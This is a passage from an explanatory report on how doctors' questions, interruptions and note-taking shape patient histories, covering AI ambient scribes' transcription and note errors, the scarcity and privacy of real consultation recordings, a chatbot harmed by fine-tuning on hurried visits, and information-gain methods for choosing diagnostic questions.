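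The interviewer also asked the same people how many other remedies they had tried. They reported an average of 3.3 when the interviewer offered "1? 2? 3?" as examples, and 5.2 when the examples were "1? 5? 10?". Answer options on a waiting-room tablet create the same problem, because patients take them as a guide to what a normal answer looks like.

The best evidence on open and closed questions comes from drug trials, where staff ask volunteers about side effects. *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health in order to collect information*, a 2018 review by Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, covers 33 studies, most of which compared an open question with a checklist of symptoms. People reported more on the checklists. In the studies that allowed the comparison, the share of participants who reported at least one problem was only 12% to 64% as large with an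 open question as with a checklist.

Some of the extra reports are probably trivial. In six of the studies, open questions tended to bring out the more severe or bothersome problems, and some milder ones appeared only when staff asked about them specifically. But in two other studies, participants mentioned quite severe problems only in an interview. Cochrane concludes that the methods may complement each other, which supports the usual advice to start with an open question and then narrow down. That order also limits the damage from leading questions, because the patient gives an account before the doctor suggests anything.

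Open questions can also help patients report their medicines, although patients remember more when a form names the type of drug. According to *Open-ended questions improve accuracy of patient medication lists*, a news report in the University of Illinois at Chicago's UIC Today, an open question at the start made agreement between the patient's account and the medical record about three times as likely, but 42% of the medicines patients reported still did not match the record. Agreement is only a rough test of accuracy, since the patient and the record can both be wrong.

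A single word in a doctor's question can also affect which concerns a patient raises. Many patients come with more than one concern and mention only the first. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007), John Heritage and colleagues had American family doctors ask a follow-up question once the patient had described the main problem. Some doctors asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" and others replaced "anything" with "something". The 224 patients had listed their concerns on a form beforehand, so the researchers could count those left unaddressed. The "something" question eliminated 78% of the unmet concerns compared with visits in which doctors did not ask a follow-up question, while "anything" made no clear difference. Neither question made visits longer. Linguists explain that "any" invites a "no" because English speakers usually use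 it with negatives ("I don't have any pain").

A British trial did not reproduce the finding. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, randomised 21 general practitioners to ask about "any" other concerns, ask about "some" other concerns, or consult as usual. Across 320 patients, the wording had no apparent effect on how many concerns patients raised. One likely reason is that patients were already raising most of their concerns. Only nine of the 252 patients with complete questionnaires left without raising everything they had planned to, and in about half of the visits without a scripted question, patients brought up extra concerns unprompted. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect, and "Are there some other concerns?" is an odder question than the American one. Leydon and colleagues suspect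 that timing matters more than wording. Doctors who consulted as usual tended to ask about other concerns late in the visit, if at all, when there was less time to deal with them.

### How long patients get to speak

Doctors often cut the patient's opening account short. In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues analysed recordings of 112 visits in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Doctors asked patients the reason for their visit in 40 of these (36%), more often in primary care (49%) than in specialist clinics (20%). They interrupted the answer in 27 of those 40 visits, after a median of 11 seconds. The 13 patients who were not interrupted finished in a median of 6 seconds.

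The 11-second figure, which many people quote as proof that doctors don't listen, comes from unusual visits. The visits were recorded in trials of tools that help patients choose a treatment for a known condition, such as osteoporosis or an overactive thyroid, so the doctor often knew why the patient was there. The study also defined interruptions broadly. Even "tell me more about this pain" counted if it stopped the patient from finishing, although most interruptions were closed questions.

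The 6-second figure is harder to interpret because it describes only the patients who finished. Someone with a short answer finishes before the doctor can interrupt, so these are mostly patients with little to say. Singh Ospina and colleagues suspect that many of them were saying they had no concerns. In a letter to the journal, Mohammed and Yeung (2019) called the interpretation self-contradictory, arguing that if patients need only 6 seconds, at least half of those interrupted at 11 seconds should already have stated their concern. That doesn't follow, because the interrupted patients might have needed much longer.

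In 2002, Wolf Langewitz and colleagues measured how long 335 patients at a hospital outpatient clinic in Basel spoke when doctors listened until the patient handed the conversation back. Patients spoke for an average of 92 seconds, and 78% finished within two minutes. Seven spoke for more than five minutes, and their doctors considered what they said important. Patients in primary care usually need less than 30 seconds. *Review of interruptions in a pediatric subspecialty outpatient clinic* cites a 1999 study in which doctors redirected patients after 23 seconds, though uninterrupted patients needed only about 6 seconds more.

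A German guide to examining dizzy patients, *The “difficult” patient*, says that letting patients speak freely for two minutes usually does not lengthen the consultation. In the American recordings, visits were longer when doctors asked for the patient's concerns (a median of 35 minutes, compared with 27 when they did not), but doctors were not assigned to ask or not ask, and a longer visit gives them more time to ask.

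Fewer studies have measured whether doctors miss information when they interrupt patients. Singh Ospina and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which doctors who did not ask for the patient's concerns understood the main reasons for the visit 24% less well. This finding supports asking about concerns, but only indirectly supports letting patients finish speaking.

### Two interviewers, one patient

If questions and interruptions shape the account, two doctors may get different histories from the same person. In 1951, the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane and colleagues reported that doctors interviewing comparable groups of coal miners found symptoms such as cough and phlegm at very different rates.

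In a more recent study of 330 patients with chest pain, cardiologists judged whether each patient's pain was typical of heart disease. When a second cardiologist repeated the assessment, the two agreed with a kappa of only 0.29, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They also estimated the probability of disease, and one doctor's figure could be 71 percentage points below the other's or 51 points above it. A judgement of "typical" pain had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, which would raise the chance of blocked coronary arteries from 48%, the share of these patients who had them, to about 56%. The disagreement reflects both what the doctors heard and how they interpreted it. A patient may also answer differently the second time, as about half of the dizzy patients did within minutes.

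Some teachers tell trainees that there are no poor historians, only poor history-takers. They argue that the doctor writes the history, so a muddled one reflects the doctor's questions. Much of the evidence supports them. Patients who could not settle on a type of dizziness gave consistent answers about its timing and triggers, and American patients who had kept quiet about a second problem mentioned it when the doctor asked a better question.

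The slogan fails when patients cannot supply the information, as with dementia or delirium, and it can also fail when they seem able to. *Recalling Pain and Other Symptoms* describes William Labbe, a keen jogger whose doctor prescribed Inderal (propranolol) for high blood pressure. Labbe died of acute respiratory failure about a year later, in 1983, and his doctor learned of a relevant part of his medical history only after his death. The article presents Labbe as having failed to remember symptoms he had recently experienced. Doctors avoid propranolol in people with asthma because it can narrow the airways, so it is worth asking directly about breathing before prescribing it. A good question makes a useful answer more likely but does not guarantee one.

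### Interviews by machine

A computer can ask every patient the same question in the same words without running out of time. In 1966, Warner Slack and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin described a computer that took allergy histories. It displayed questions on a screen, the patient answered on a keyboard, and the answers determined which questions came next. Today's waiting-room tablets work in much the same way, and Danderyd Hospital in Stockholm has tested a computerised history for emergency patients with chest pain.

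Fixed questions remove the variation between interviewers, but a badly worded question then misleads every patient in the same direction. A chatbot built on a large language model reintroduces some of that variation, because it composes each question itself and can include an assumption as easily as a doctor can. Its advantage is that it can store the exact question beside the answer.

Patients seem to prefer chatbots to online forms. In *Virtual conversational agents versus online forms* (Welch, 2022), people recruited online completed the same health assessment with a chatbot and on a web form. Of the 206 whose data were usable, 69.9% preferred the chatbot, although it took longer. The researchers excluded another 185 participants to protect data quality, and the study measured people's experience rather than the accuracy or completeness of their answers.

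People might also answer a computer more honestly. Many people who withhold information from clinicians do so because they fear judgement, and a computer might not provoke that fear. Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this in 2014 by having 239 adults talk about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed a computer was running it and others believed a person was controlling it from another room, regardless of which was true. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression. They also showed more sadness, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The interviewer looked the same to everyone, so the difference came from what people believed.

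In a later study by Lucas's group, a small number of American service members back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to an animated interviewer than on the military's official health questionnaire or an anonymous copy of it. The official form goes on a soldier's record, so privacy concerns could explain why they reported fewer symptoms there. Privacy can't explain the gap with the anonymous copy, but that gap could reflect other differences between an interview and a form, such as the chance to ask follow-up questions.

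Privacy probably explains much of the older evidence too. In a 1998 American survey of teenage boys, 5.5% of those who heard the questions through headphones and answered on a computer reported sex with another male, compared with 1.5% of those who filled in a paper form. The paper form was already fairly private, though an interviewer was nearby and anyone could read the page. But a 2017 meta-analysis by Timo Gnambs and Kai Kaspar found that people gave socially desirable answers about equally often on computers and on paper.

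More conversational software may lose some of the advantage. In a 2018 experiment by Ryan Schuetzler and colleagues, people gave more socially desirable answers to sensitive questions when a chatbot responded more relevantly to what they said. Annabell Ho and colleagues found in the same year that people who talked about their feelings disclosed about as much, and benefited about as much, whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person. So people sometimes tell a machine more, mostly when the subject is embarrassing and the answer seems private. A hospital chatbot that files its transcript in the patient's record does not offer that privacy, and patients who fear the consequences of an answer have as much reason to hold back as before.

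### What the doctor writes down

After the interview, the doctor decides what to record. In 2020, Saul Weiner and colleagues published a study comparing doctors' notes with secret recordings of the visits. Actors posing as patients made the recordings while visiting 36 doctors, who had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. The notes from 105 visits contained 636 errors, about six per visit. In 455 cases, the note left out something that had happened, and in 181 it recorded something that had not. Ninety per cent of the notes contained at least one error. The actors were not really ill, but the doctors had no reason to write these notes differently from any others.

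Some of the invented findings probably come from templates, which can fill in a normal examination or a list of absent symptoms with one click. American doctors also have a financial reason to write more, because insurers pay partly according to what the note contains. The note justified a higher charge than the recording did in 21 visits, and a lower one in only four.

In 2020, Sigall Bell and colleagues reported on a survey at three American health systems that let patients read their notes online. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. Among the mistakes that patients called very serious, the most common concerned diagnoses (27.5%) and the medical history (23.9%). Nobody checked the reports against a recording, and a patient's memory of the visit may itself be wrong. Most of the people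 invited did not reply, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to. The survey could also have undercounted mistakes, since patients cannot notice every error, particularly in technical passages.

Records also leave out events that patients remember. Physicians reviewed interviews with 998 people recently hospitalized in Massachusetts, along with their medical records, looking for harm caused by treatment. They found at least one such event in 23% of patients from the interviews and in 11% from the records.

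### Speech recognition and ambient scribes

An ambient scribe records the whole consultation, but its note can still contain errors. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two-stage design. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript that labels who is speaking, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. The language model usually works only from the transcript, so it can't recover words that speech recognition got wrong.

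Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *A Dataset of Robot-Patient and Doctor-Patient Medical Dialogues for Spoken Language Processing* (Cuayáhuitl and Jang, 2026) puts the rate for earlier medical systems at 12% to 30%. The paper's practice consultations average 531 words, so that would mean roughly 64 to 159 errors in each. The rate counts every word equally, but in medicine losing the "no" from "no chest pain" matters far more than losing an "um".

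Language models can cope with a fair amount of noise from automatic transcription. Cuayáhuitl and Jang gave three models part of a consultation and asked them to pick the doctor's next line from 20 options. Each model received either a manual transcript or one in which software had transcribed the patient's words. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71% with the manual transcripts and 75% with the automatic ones, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 63% to 56%. The patients were unpaid volunteers, mostly students, working from a printed description of their illness. The task tests whether a model can follow a conversation, and a model could choose a sensible next question even if it had the wrong dose of a drug.

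Speech recognition software sometimes invents text. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper made up whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested, and did so more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Attributing words to the wrong speaker can do similar damage. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that if the software attributes a patient's words to the doctor, a complaint becomes a clinical finding. The software can also get drug names, units and quantities wrong, because it has no access to the packet.

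The note-writing stage mostly fails by leaving things out. In 2024, Annessa Kernberg and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from simulated consultations and counted an average of 23.6 errors per case, of which 86% were omissions. Elham Asgari and colleagues published a larger measurement in 2025, in which clinicians checked model-written notes against consultation transcripts sentence by sentence:

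| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors that could affect diagnosis or treatment | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |

Invented sentences were more likely than omissions to be serious errors, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many serious errors. Omissions are also harder for a doctor to catch, because the doctor has to remember what was said to notice that it is missing from the note.

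These figures can't be compared directly with the six errors per visit in doctors' own notes, because the studies counted errors differently. Kernberg and colleagues' 23.6 errors therefore do not show that GPT-4 wrote worse notes than Weiner's doctors, nor does the 1.47% show that the newer software writes better ones. Asgari and colleagues also started from transcripts, so their rates leave out any errors that speech recognition would have added.

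Conditions in the room also affect the account. In Indian government hospitals, a doctor may see more than 200 outpatients a day for about two minutes each, often in a noisy room and in a mixture of languages. Relatives often answer for the patient, so scribe software has to tell at least three voices apart. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India and found that each tested its product mainly on its own data, so hospitals have no way to compare them.

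### What a reader of the note cannot know

A note may contain the phrase "no palpitations" for several reasons. The patient may have said so in answer to an open question about the heart, or to "No palpitations, I take it?" A relative may have answered, or the doctor may have asked about "palpitations" when the patient did not know the word. A template may have supplied the phrase without anyone asking. These situations justify different amounts of confidence, but a model given only the note gets the same two words each time.

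In the earlier example, a truthful "no" lowers the chance of disease from 10% to 2.4%. Suppose doctors skip the question in 30% of visits and the template fills in "no" anyway. "No" then appears in the notes of 44% of people with the disease (the 20% who lack the symptom, plus 30% of the 80% who have it) and 93% of people without it (90%, plus 30% of the other 10%). A reader who sees "no" should put the chance of disease at 5.0%, about twice the figure for a truthful "no". The chance would be the same if doctors always asked but patients forgot the symptom 30% of the time, so a reader cannot tell from the note alone whether the patient forgot or the doctor never asked.

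Omissions are just as ambiguous. If a note does not mention palpitations, the doctor may not have asked about them, or may have asked, heard "no" and thought it not worth recording. A transcript makes it easy to tell which happened, if the speech recognition caught the question. But if the doctor did not ask, even a perfect transcript will not contain the answer.

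## Which conversations exist as training data and what models learn from them

Most of the consultations that developers can download were performed by actors, typed on websites by patients and doctors, or generated by a language model. Hospitals and companies hold far more recordings of real visits, because ambient scribes make them every day, but they keep nearly all of these recordings private.

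### Recordings from real clinics

Jaiswal and colleagues surveyed datasets of patient-clinician conversations and found only one from Indian clinics. It has 162 audio files of psychiatric consultations in English, Hindi and Kannada, and its creators have not released it. In *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) looked for an openly available American collection and found none.

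*The ‘One in a Million’ study* describes a British archive of 327 consultations with 23 general practitioners in the west of England. Researchers need permission to use it. *‘It feels like my metabolism has shut down’*, an analysis of one consultation, required approval from a National Health Service ethics committee, clearance from a data access committee in Bristol, and a licence. Cuayáhuitl and Jang list only one other speech collection with real patients, 2,000 hours of audio sold by the company Defined.ai.

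*Observer* (Johnson, Alasaly and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest American equivalent, a collection being built in adult primary care clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. The first report covers 100 visits, and the team planned to reach 200 by the end of 2026. The British and American archives together hold about as many visits as two busy doctors in an Indian government hospital see in a day. Each visit in the American collection has video of the room, video from head-mounted cameras, a transcript, the clinical note and a log of what the doctor did in the electronic record. Researchers have to apply for access and be verified.

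### Typed, broadcast, acted and generated consultations

The largest collections come from medical websites where patients write to doctors. One of them, MedDialog, has about 3.4 million Chinese conversations and 250,000 English ones, and anyone can download it. The patients are real, but they write in their own time and the doctor replies later, so the conversations contain no interruptions or hesitations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* that most such collections consist mainly of single questions and answers or loosely structured exchanges. A model can learn from them how doctors give advice, but much less about how they take a history.

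*DocTalkBN* (Saha, Naznin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more unusual source, 1,515 calls from patients to doctors on Bangladeshi television health programmes, which broadcasters had posted on YouTube. The callers speak unscripted Bengali. But a call averages only 3.2 turns, which leaves the doctor room for about one follow-up question, and the doctors do 64% of the talking.

Acted consultations are closest to a clinic visit in form. PriMock57 contains 57 mock primary care consultations between clinicians and actors, and ACI-Bench has 207 role-played visits, each with a clinical note. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) adds 240 practice consultations in French, about 30 hours of audio, which 99 sixth-year medical students recorded for 23 exam scenarios. Cuayáhuitl and Jang's collection of practice consultations is larger, with 581 dialogues and 111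 hours of speech. For MTS-Dialog, health professionals wrote about 1,700 short conversations from existing clinical notes, so the conversations can contain little beyond what a clinician had already thought worth recording.

Researchers keep reusing the same few sets of acted conversations, so a new dataset name doesn't always mean new conversations. *When Multiple Scripts Matter* (2026), for example, builds a new test of medical speech recognition from 316 of the 1,487 dialogues in ACI-Bench, PriMock57 and MTS-Dialog.

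Developers can generate as much dialogue as they want, but its quality varies. NoteChat is a large English collection that an older OpenAI model generated from published case reports. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025), a project on turning consultations into medical orders, excluded it because too many of its dialogues were poor. Li and colleagues started from 256 real recordings at a Chinese cardiology department and generated 9,714 dialogues, about 38 per recording, by varying the patients' ages, symptoms, moods and ways of speaking. The collection is therefore much less varied than its size suggests.

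| Origin | Main collections | Languages | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in clinics | One in a Million (327 consultations), Observer (100 visits in its first report), Indian psychiatric set (162 files) | English; Hindi and Kannada in the Indian set | Licence or application; Indian set private |
| Typed on websites | MedDialog (about 3.7 million), ReMeDi (96,900), MedDG (17,800) | Mostly Chinese, some English | Public |
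| Broadcast calls | DocTalkBN (1,515 calls) | Bengali | Public |
| Acted or written | MTS-Dialog (1,700), Cuayáhuitl and Jang (581), ACI-Bench (207), Eka Care (156), PriMock57 (57) | Mostly English; Hindi and Marathi in Eka Care's | Public; Cuayáhuitl and Jang's for non-commercial use |
| Generated by models | NoteChat, Li and colleagues (9,714) | English, Chinese | NoteChat public |

Shailya and colleagues measured how real, acted and generated medical conversations differ. They used 150 conversations from real visits in Telugu, a language of southern India, taken from a healthcare provider's private collection, and 150 acted ones in Hindi. They also used a Google model to generate Indian consultations in both languages.

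| | Real (Telugu) | Acted (Hindi) | Generated (Telugu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's turns that interrupt the patient | 23% | 12% | about 0% |
| Patient's answers that drift beyond the question | 59% | 48% | 8% |
| Patient's answers given with full confidence | 32% | 38% | 79% |
| History-taking turns for each treatment turn | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.9 |

The acted consultations resemble the real ones far more than the generated ones do. In the generated consultations, patients know the answers and doctors move on to treatment early, so the training data for a model trained only on them would include few patients like BW. The gap between the real and acted columns is harder to interpret because the languages and clinics also differ. A language model did the labelling, though its labels agreed well with those of two people on a small sample.

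### Why real recordings stay private

Researchers need the patient's permission, and many patients refuse. The British team approached 485 people. Of the 421 who were eligible, 334 agreed to take part, and 300 of those also allowed other researchers to use their recordings. In Pennsylvania, 129 of 210 patients agreed, but 29 of them were never recorded because of illness, rescheduling or logistical problems. The Pennsylvania team gave participants gift cards, and anyone who came with a patient also had to sign a form.

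Speech is also harder to anonymize than a transcript, because a voice can identify someone even when they say nothing personal. Johnson and colleagues' software transcribes the recording, finds identifying details, cuts them from the audio, disguises the voices and blurs the faces. Its de-identification rate for video was 91% on the first 11 hours of visits, so a person still has to check the result. Disguising a voice may also make a recording less useful for training speech recognition, which has to work on patients' real voices.

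Preparing these conversations as data costs money. For Li and colleagues' 256 recordings, six trained annotators checked the transcripts against the audio, and the team ran its transcription software on its own machines to protect patients' privacy.

Companies that have recordings have little reason to share them. *WER is Unaware* (2025) tested how transcription errors distort what patients say, using 21 mock dialogues from PriMock57 and 21 real calls from Ufonia, a company whose software phones patients after cataract surgery. The team published clinicians' labels for the mock dialogues, but Ufonia owns the real calls and does not allow them to be shared. Other researchers can therefore repeat only the half of the study that used mock patients.

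### Whether scribe companies can train on their recordings

The organisations that Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed in India have each built a data collection. One estimated that about three-quarters of its 120 million patient records were Indian. Another recorded clinical sessions through medical colleges, and a third had gathered medical conversations in more than 50 languages. Some also keep doctors' corrections to draft notes, which are valuable because each shows both a mistake and how to fix it. One organisation said it stored these corrections subject to customer agreements and privacy constraints. A scribe company's customer is usually a hospital or clinic, so patients may have no direct say in the agreement.

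In the United States, whether recorded conversations can become training data depends partly on whether they still identify the patients. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital pass recordings to a scribe company that works on its behalf. If its contract with the hospital allows, the company may remove the identifying details and reuse what is left, which the law no longer protects. Using identifiable recordings to improve the company's own products generally requires the patient's written permission. The rules list voiceprints among the identifying details, so a company can reuse an anonymised transcript much more easily than the audio.

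Patients have started to challenge these arrangements in court. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio claims the scribe company Abridge transferred recordings to its own servers and used them to improve its products without proper consent from parents. The parent who sued says nobody told the family the software was on, a complaint that WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) also reports. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a second class action, in Pennsylvania, where everyone in a private conversation generally has to agree to a recording. That suit argues that health-care providers'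 use of AI breaks the state's wiretapping law.

Patients may not have a right to the recordings either. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a case in which a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. If other courts agree, patients could be unable to get copies of recordings that a company may lawfully learn from.

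Scribe companies can lawfully train on recordings in some circumstances, such as with patients' permission or after proper anonymisation under a contract that allows it. A patient who agrees to be recorded for the clinical note has not agreed to have the recording used to train a commercial product. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their data under shared rules and release only controlled subsets for testing, which would at least let outsiders compare the products.

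### Who is missing, and what nobody asked

The rules for recruiting patients exclude many of those whose histories are hardest to take. The British archive accepted only adults who were consulting on their own behalf, spoke fluent English and had the mental capacity to consent. These restrictions make ethical sense, but they exclude children, patients whose relatives speak for them, and many people with dementia or delirium. Johnson and colleagues approached only three people whose first language was not English, and two took part. They also worry that doctors who fear being sued may decline to take part, which would exclude their patients.

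Acted recordings do not fill these gaps. Cuayáhuitl and Jang's participants played patients with heart failure, angina, shoulder pain and Lewy body dementia, which affects memory and attention. But 87% of these volunteers were aged 18 to 24, and they could consult their printed descriptions. Relatives often answer for the patient in Indian clinics, but they speak in only about one in ten of the 316 dialogues in *When Multiple Scripts Matter*. Only 44 of the 1,515 television calls in DocTalkBN ended with advice to seek urgent care, presumably because few people phone a programme in an emergency.

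As with notes, a recording contains no answer to a question the doctor never asked, and this can mislead a model about how common a symptom is. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have been waking up breathless at night, and none of them mentions it unprompted. Doctors ask only the 300 patients who look unwell, and 120 of these say yes, so the other 80 cases go unrecorded. A model that treats silence as a "no" would estimate that 12% of patients have the symptom, and one that learns only from the recorded answers would estimate 40%. The true figure is 20%, which can't be worked out from the recordings alone.

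A model that learns to copy these doctors would ask about breathlessness in roughly three visits out of ten. It couldn't learn from the recordings that this is too few, because they end before anyone finds out what the doctor missed. Linking the recordings to later medical records would help. Three months after the visit, the British team checked patients' records for related consultations, which might reveal some missed problems. Johnson and colleagues' data stop 48 hours after the visit, too soon to reveal most missed problems.

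### What a chatbot learned from 515 real consultations

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how training on ordinary consultations affects a chatbot. Their chatbot, PreA, uses OpenAI's small GPT-4.0 mini model. It interviews patients before they see a specialist, then writes the specialist a report with the history, up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The team compared two versions before testing it on patients in a randomised trial.

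The first version followed instructions that the team had refined with 209 people in 11 Chinese provinces, more than half of them patients or caregivers and the rest health workers, and then with AI-simulated patients. The second was the same chatbot fine-tuned on 515 recordings of real consultations from rural clinics and urban health centres in those provinces. Of these recordings, 266 came from rural areas and 401 from provinces with below-average incomes. Average consultation lengths ranged from 1.55 to 3.98 minutes, and the consultations totalled 199,145 Chinese words, about 387 each. Local team members corrected the transcripts by hand because the originals were full of interruptions, ungrammatical speech and references to examinations that nobody had described aloud.

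Both versions then interviewed 300 AI-simulated patients whom the team had not used for refinement. A language model had written the patient profiles from real cases, and five doctors had checked them all. Experts who did not know which version had produced which report then scored the reports from 1 to 5:

| | Without the recordings | With the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
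| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The version trained on the recordings offered no diagnosis in 90 of the 300 cases, and in 118 it did not suggest tests the patient needed. It skipped parts of the history that guidelines recommend, left out basic details such as age and sex, and adopted the clinicians' unfriendly tone. Tao and colleagues conclude that it had copied the habits of overstretched primary care.

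Fine-tuning could cause this because it makes the lines in the training examples more probable, whether or not they are good medicine. If doctors in the recordings rarely asked about family illness, the model learns to ask about it rarely. PreA was instructed to take a thorough history, but Tao and colleagues say that fine-tuning overrides instructions when the two conflict.

Some of the omissions may have been acceptable in the clinic. A doctor can see roughly how old a patient is without asking, whereas a chatbot knows only what someone types or says. A doctor may also settle on a diagnosis and write a prescription without naming the illness aloud. The model may have copied only what was said, without what the doctor thought or wrote down. That would help explain why diagnosis scores fell by 2.2 points and history-taking scores by only 0.7, although Tao and colleagues did not test this.

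The experiment has other limits. The 300 test patients and the patients used to refine PreA came from the same set of 600 generated profiles, and the same expert panels scored both stages, so the test favoured whichever version had stayed closest to the original design. AI-simulated patients may also respond differently from sick people to a brusque or incomplete interview. The team tried only one way of using the recordings and only one small model, which is far weaker than today's best. After the same training, a stronger model might keep more of its medical knowledge, or it might copy the doctors more faithfully.

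The experiment also did not include a model trained on thorough consultations. It is good evidence that fine-tuning a small model directly on hurried visits can do harm, but weak evidence about training on real conversations in general. Tao and colleagues call for comparisons with better primary care recordings.

### Good evidence about patients, poor examples of questioning

Saha and colleagues argue that real conversations are valuable because they are messy. Patients mix serious symptoms with trivial ones, leave out dates, repeat themselves, digress into family finances and hesitate over sensitive subjects, and an expert can learn from all of this. The comparison of real and generated Telugu consultations supports their argument, since the generated patients were far too sure of themselves. Tao and colleagues think the same kind of material can spread bad practice. Both arguments can be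 right, because the first is mainly about what patients say and the second about what doctors ask.

When developers fine-tune a chatbot to play the doctor, they usually score it only on the doctor's lines, which are the less useful half of the conversation. The patient's hesitant, rambling answers serve as context and influence the chatbot only indirectly.

To generate dialogues, Li and colleagues took the patients' symptoms, moods and ways of speaking from their cardiology recordings, but based the doctor's questions mainly on clinical guidelines, adding some follow-up questions that were common in the real consultations. They report that further training on a mix of these and the real dialogues was useful. Their study covers only coronary heart disease, and the generated dialogues are suspiciously uniform in length, at about 44 turns each. The team also filtered out some of the irregularities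 in the patients' speech, which may have removed part of what made the recordings valuable.

Developers can also use real recordings to test a system rather than train it, as Jaiswal and colleagues recommend for ambient scribes. A scribe only has to write down what people said, so the doctor's poor questions do not invalidate the test. Testing a system that asks its own questions is harder, because the recording has no answer when the system asks a better question than the doctor did.

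## How a model can choose its next question

Developers who want a model to run its own interviews usually train it with a simulated patient rather than on recordings. At each turn, the model has the answers so far and must either ask another question or stop and give a differential diagnosis. A poor question makes the patient less willing to continue, and a model that stops too soon may miss the disease.

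### What a question is worth

The usual measure of a question's value is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the diagnosis that the question is expected to bring. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system, credits the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley. If D is the diagnosis and H is the amount of uncertainty, then:

expected information gain = H(D | answers so far) − expected H(D | answers so far and the new answer)

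The vertical bar means "given". H is entropy, measured in bits. It is the sum, over all possible diagnoses, of each diagnosis's probability times the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The second term is an average because the answer is unknown until the question is asked. The model calculates how much uncertainty each possible answer would leave and weights it by that answer's probability.

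In the earlier example, 10% of patients have the disease, and the symptom occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. Before the question, the uncertainty about the disease is 0.47 bits. The table shows the effect of asking about the symptom, first if patients report it perfectly, and then if 70% of patients with the symptom and 10% of patients without it say "yes".

| | Perfect reports | Imperfect reports |
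|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patient says "yes" | 17% | 20% |
| Chance of disease after "yes" | 47% | 29% |
| Chance of disease after "no" | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Expected uncertainty after the answer | 0.31 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.16 bits | 0.06 bits |

Misreporting removes about two-thirds of the question's value. A truthful "yes" leaves the model less certain than before, because it raises the chance of disease to 47%, which is close to even. The question is still worth asking, because a "yes" means that a disease the doctor might have dismissed needs a test, and the more common "no" reduces the uncertainty.

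A model that assumes perfect reports can also choose the wrong question. Suppose another symptom occurs in 60% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, and patients always report it correctly. Asking about it yields 0.09 bits. The model would ask about the first symptom instead, because it estimates that question's yield at 0.16 bits when the true yield is 0.06. Asking dizzy patients what type of dizziness they have may well be an example of this mistake.

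### Why a trusting model stops too early

Suppose a model stops asking questions when the chance of disease rises above 95% or falls below 1%. It asks about several symptoms, each as common as the first one in the example and misreported at the same rates. We assume that the symptoms and the errors are independent. If the model treats every answer as correct, each "yes" multiplies the odds of disease by 8, so after three it calculates a 98% chance and stops. Each "yes" should have multiplied the odds by about 3.6, so the chance is 84%, and the model needed a fourth "yes" to pass 95%.

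Denials cause a bigger problem. After two "no" answers, the model that takes answers at face value estimates the chance of disease at about 0.5% and stops asking, but the actual chance is 2.7%. A model that allowed for misreporting would ask about two more symptoms before ruling the disease out. The mistake is hard to notice in the transcript, which shows a short, efficient interview and a confident conclusion.

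### Using the formula in a real system

To calculate expected information gain, a system needs the probability of each answer under each diagnosis. Many systems lack these probabilities. The system in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* has no model of how answers arise, so it scores how much of the history it has covered instead.

*MedClarify* (2026) has a language model list candidate diagnoses and write possible questions, then chooses among the questions with a version of information gain adapted to diagnosis. After each answer, it updates the probabilities of the diagnoses by Bayes' rule. The baseline is standard information gain, computed with probabilities taken directly from the language model. These probabilities may be poor, and neither method reveals whether they are.

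*MoBayes* (2026) partly allows for unreliable answers by attaching a confidence between 0 and 1 to each finding and weakening the evidence accordingly. A finding with a confidence of 0 changes nothing. In the example above, a confidence of 0.9 would cut the likelihood ratio of a "yes" from 8 to 4.3. The average confidence on the paper's benchmarks was about 0.9, and the paper describes the resulting loss of information as modest. But the loss depends on the disease, because false reports do the most damage when few patients have it. Even when simulated patients gave noisy answers or withheld them, the system reached a diagnosis within its question limit, though that diagnosis could still be wrong.

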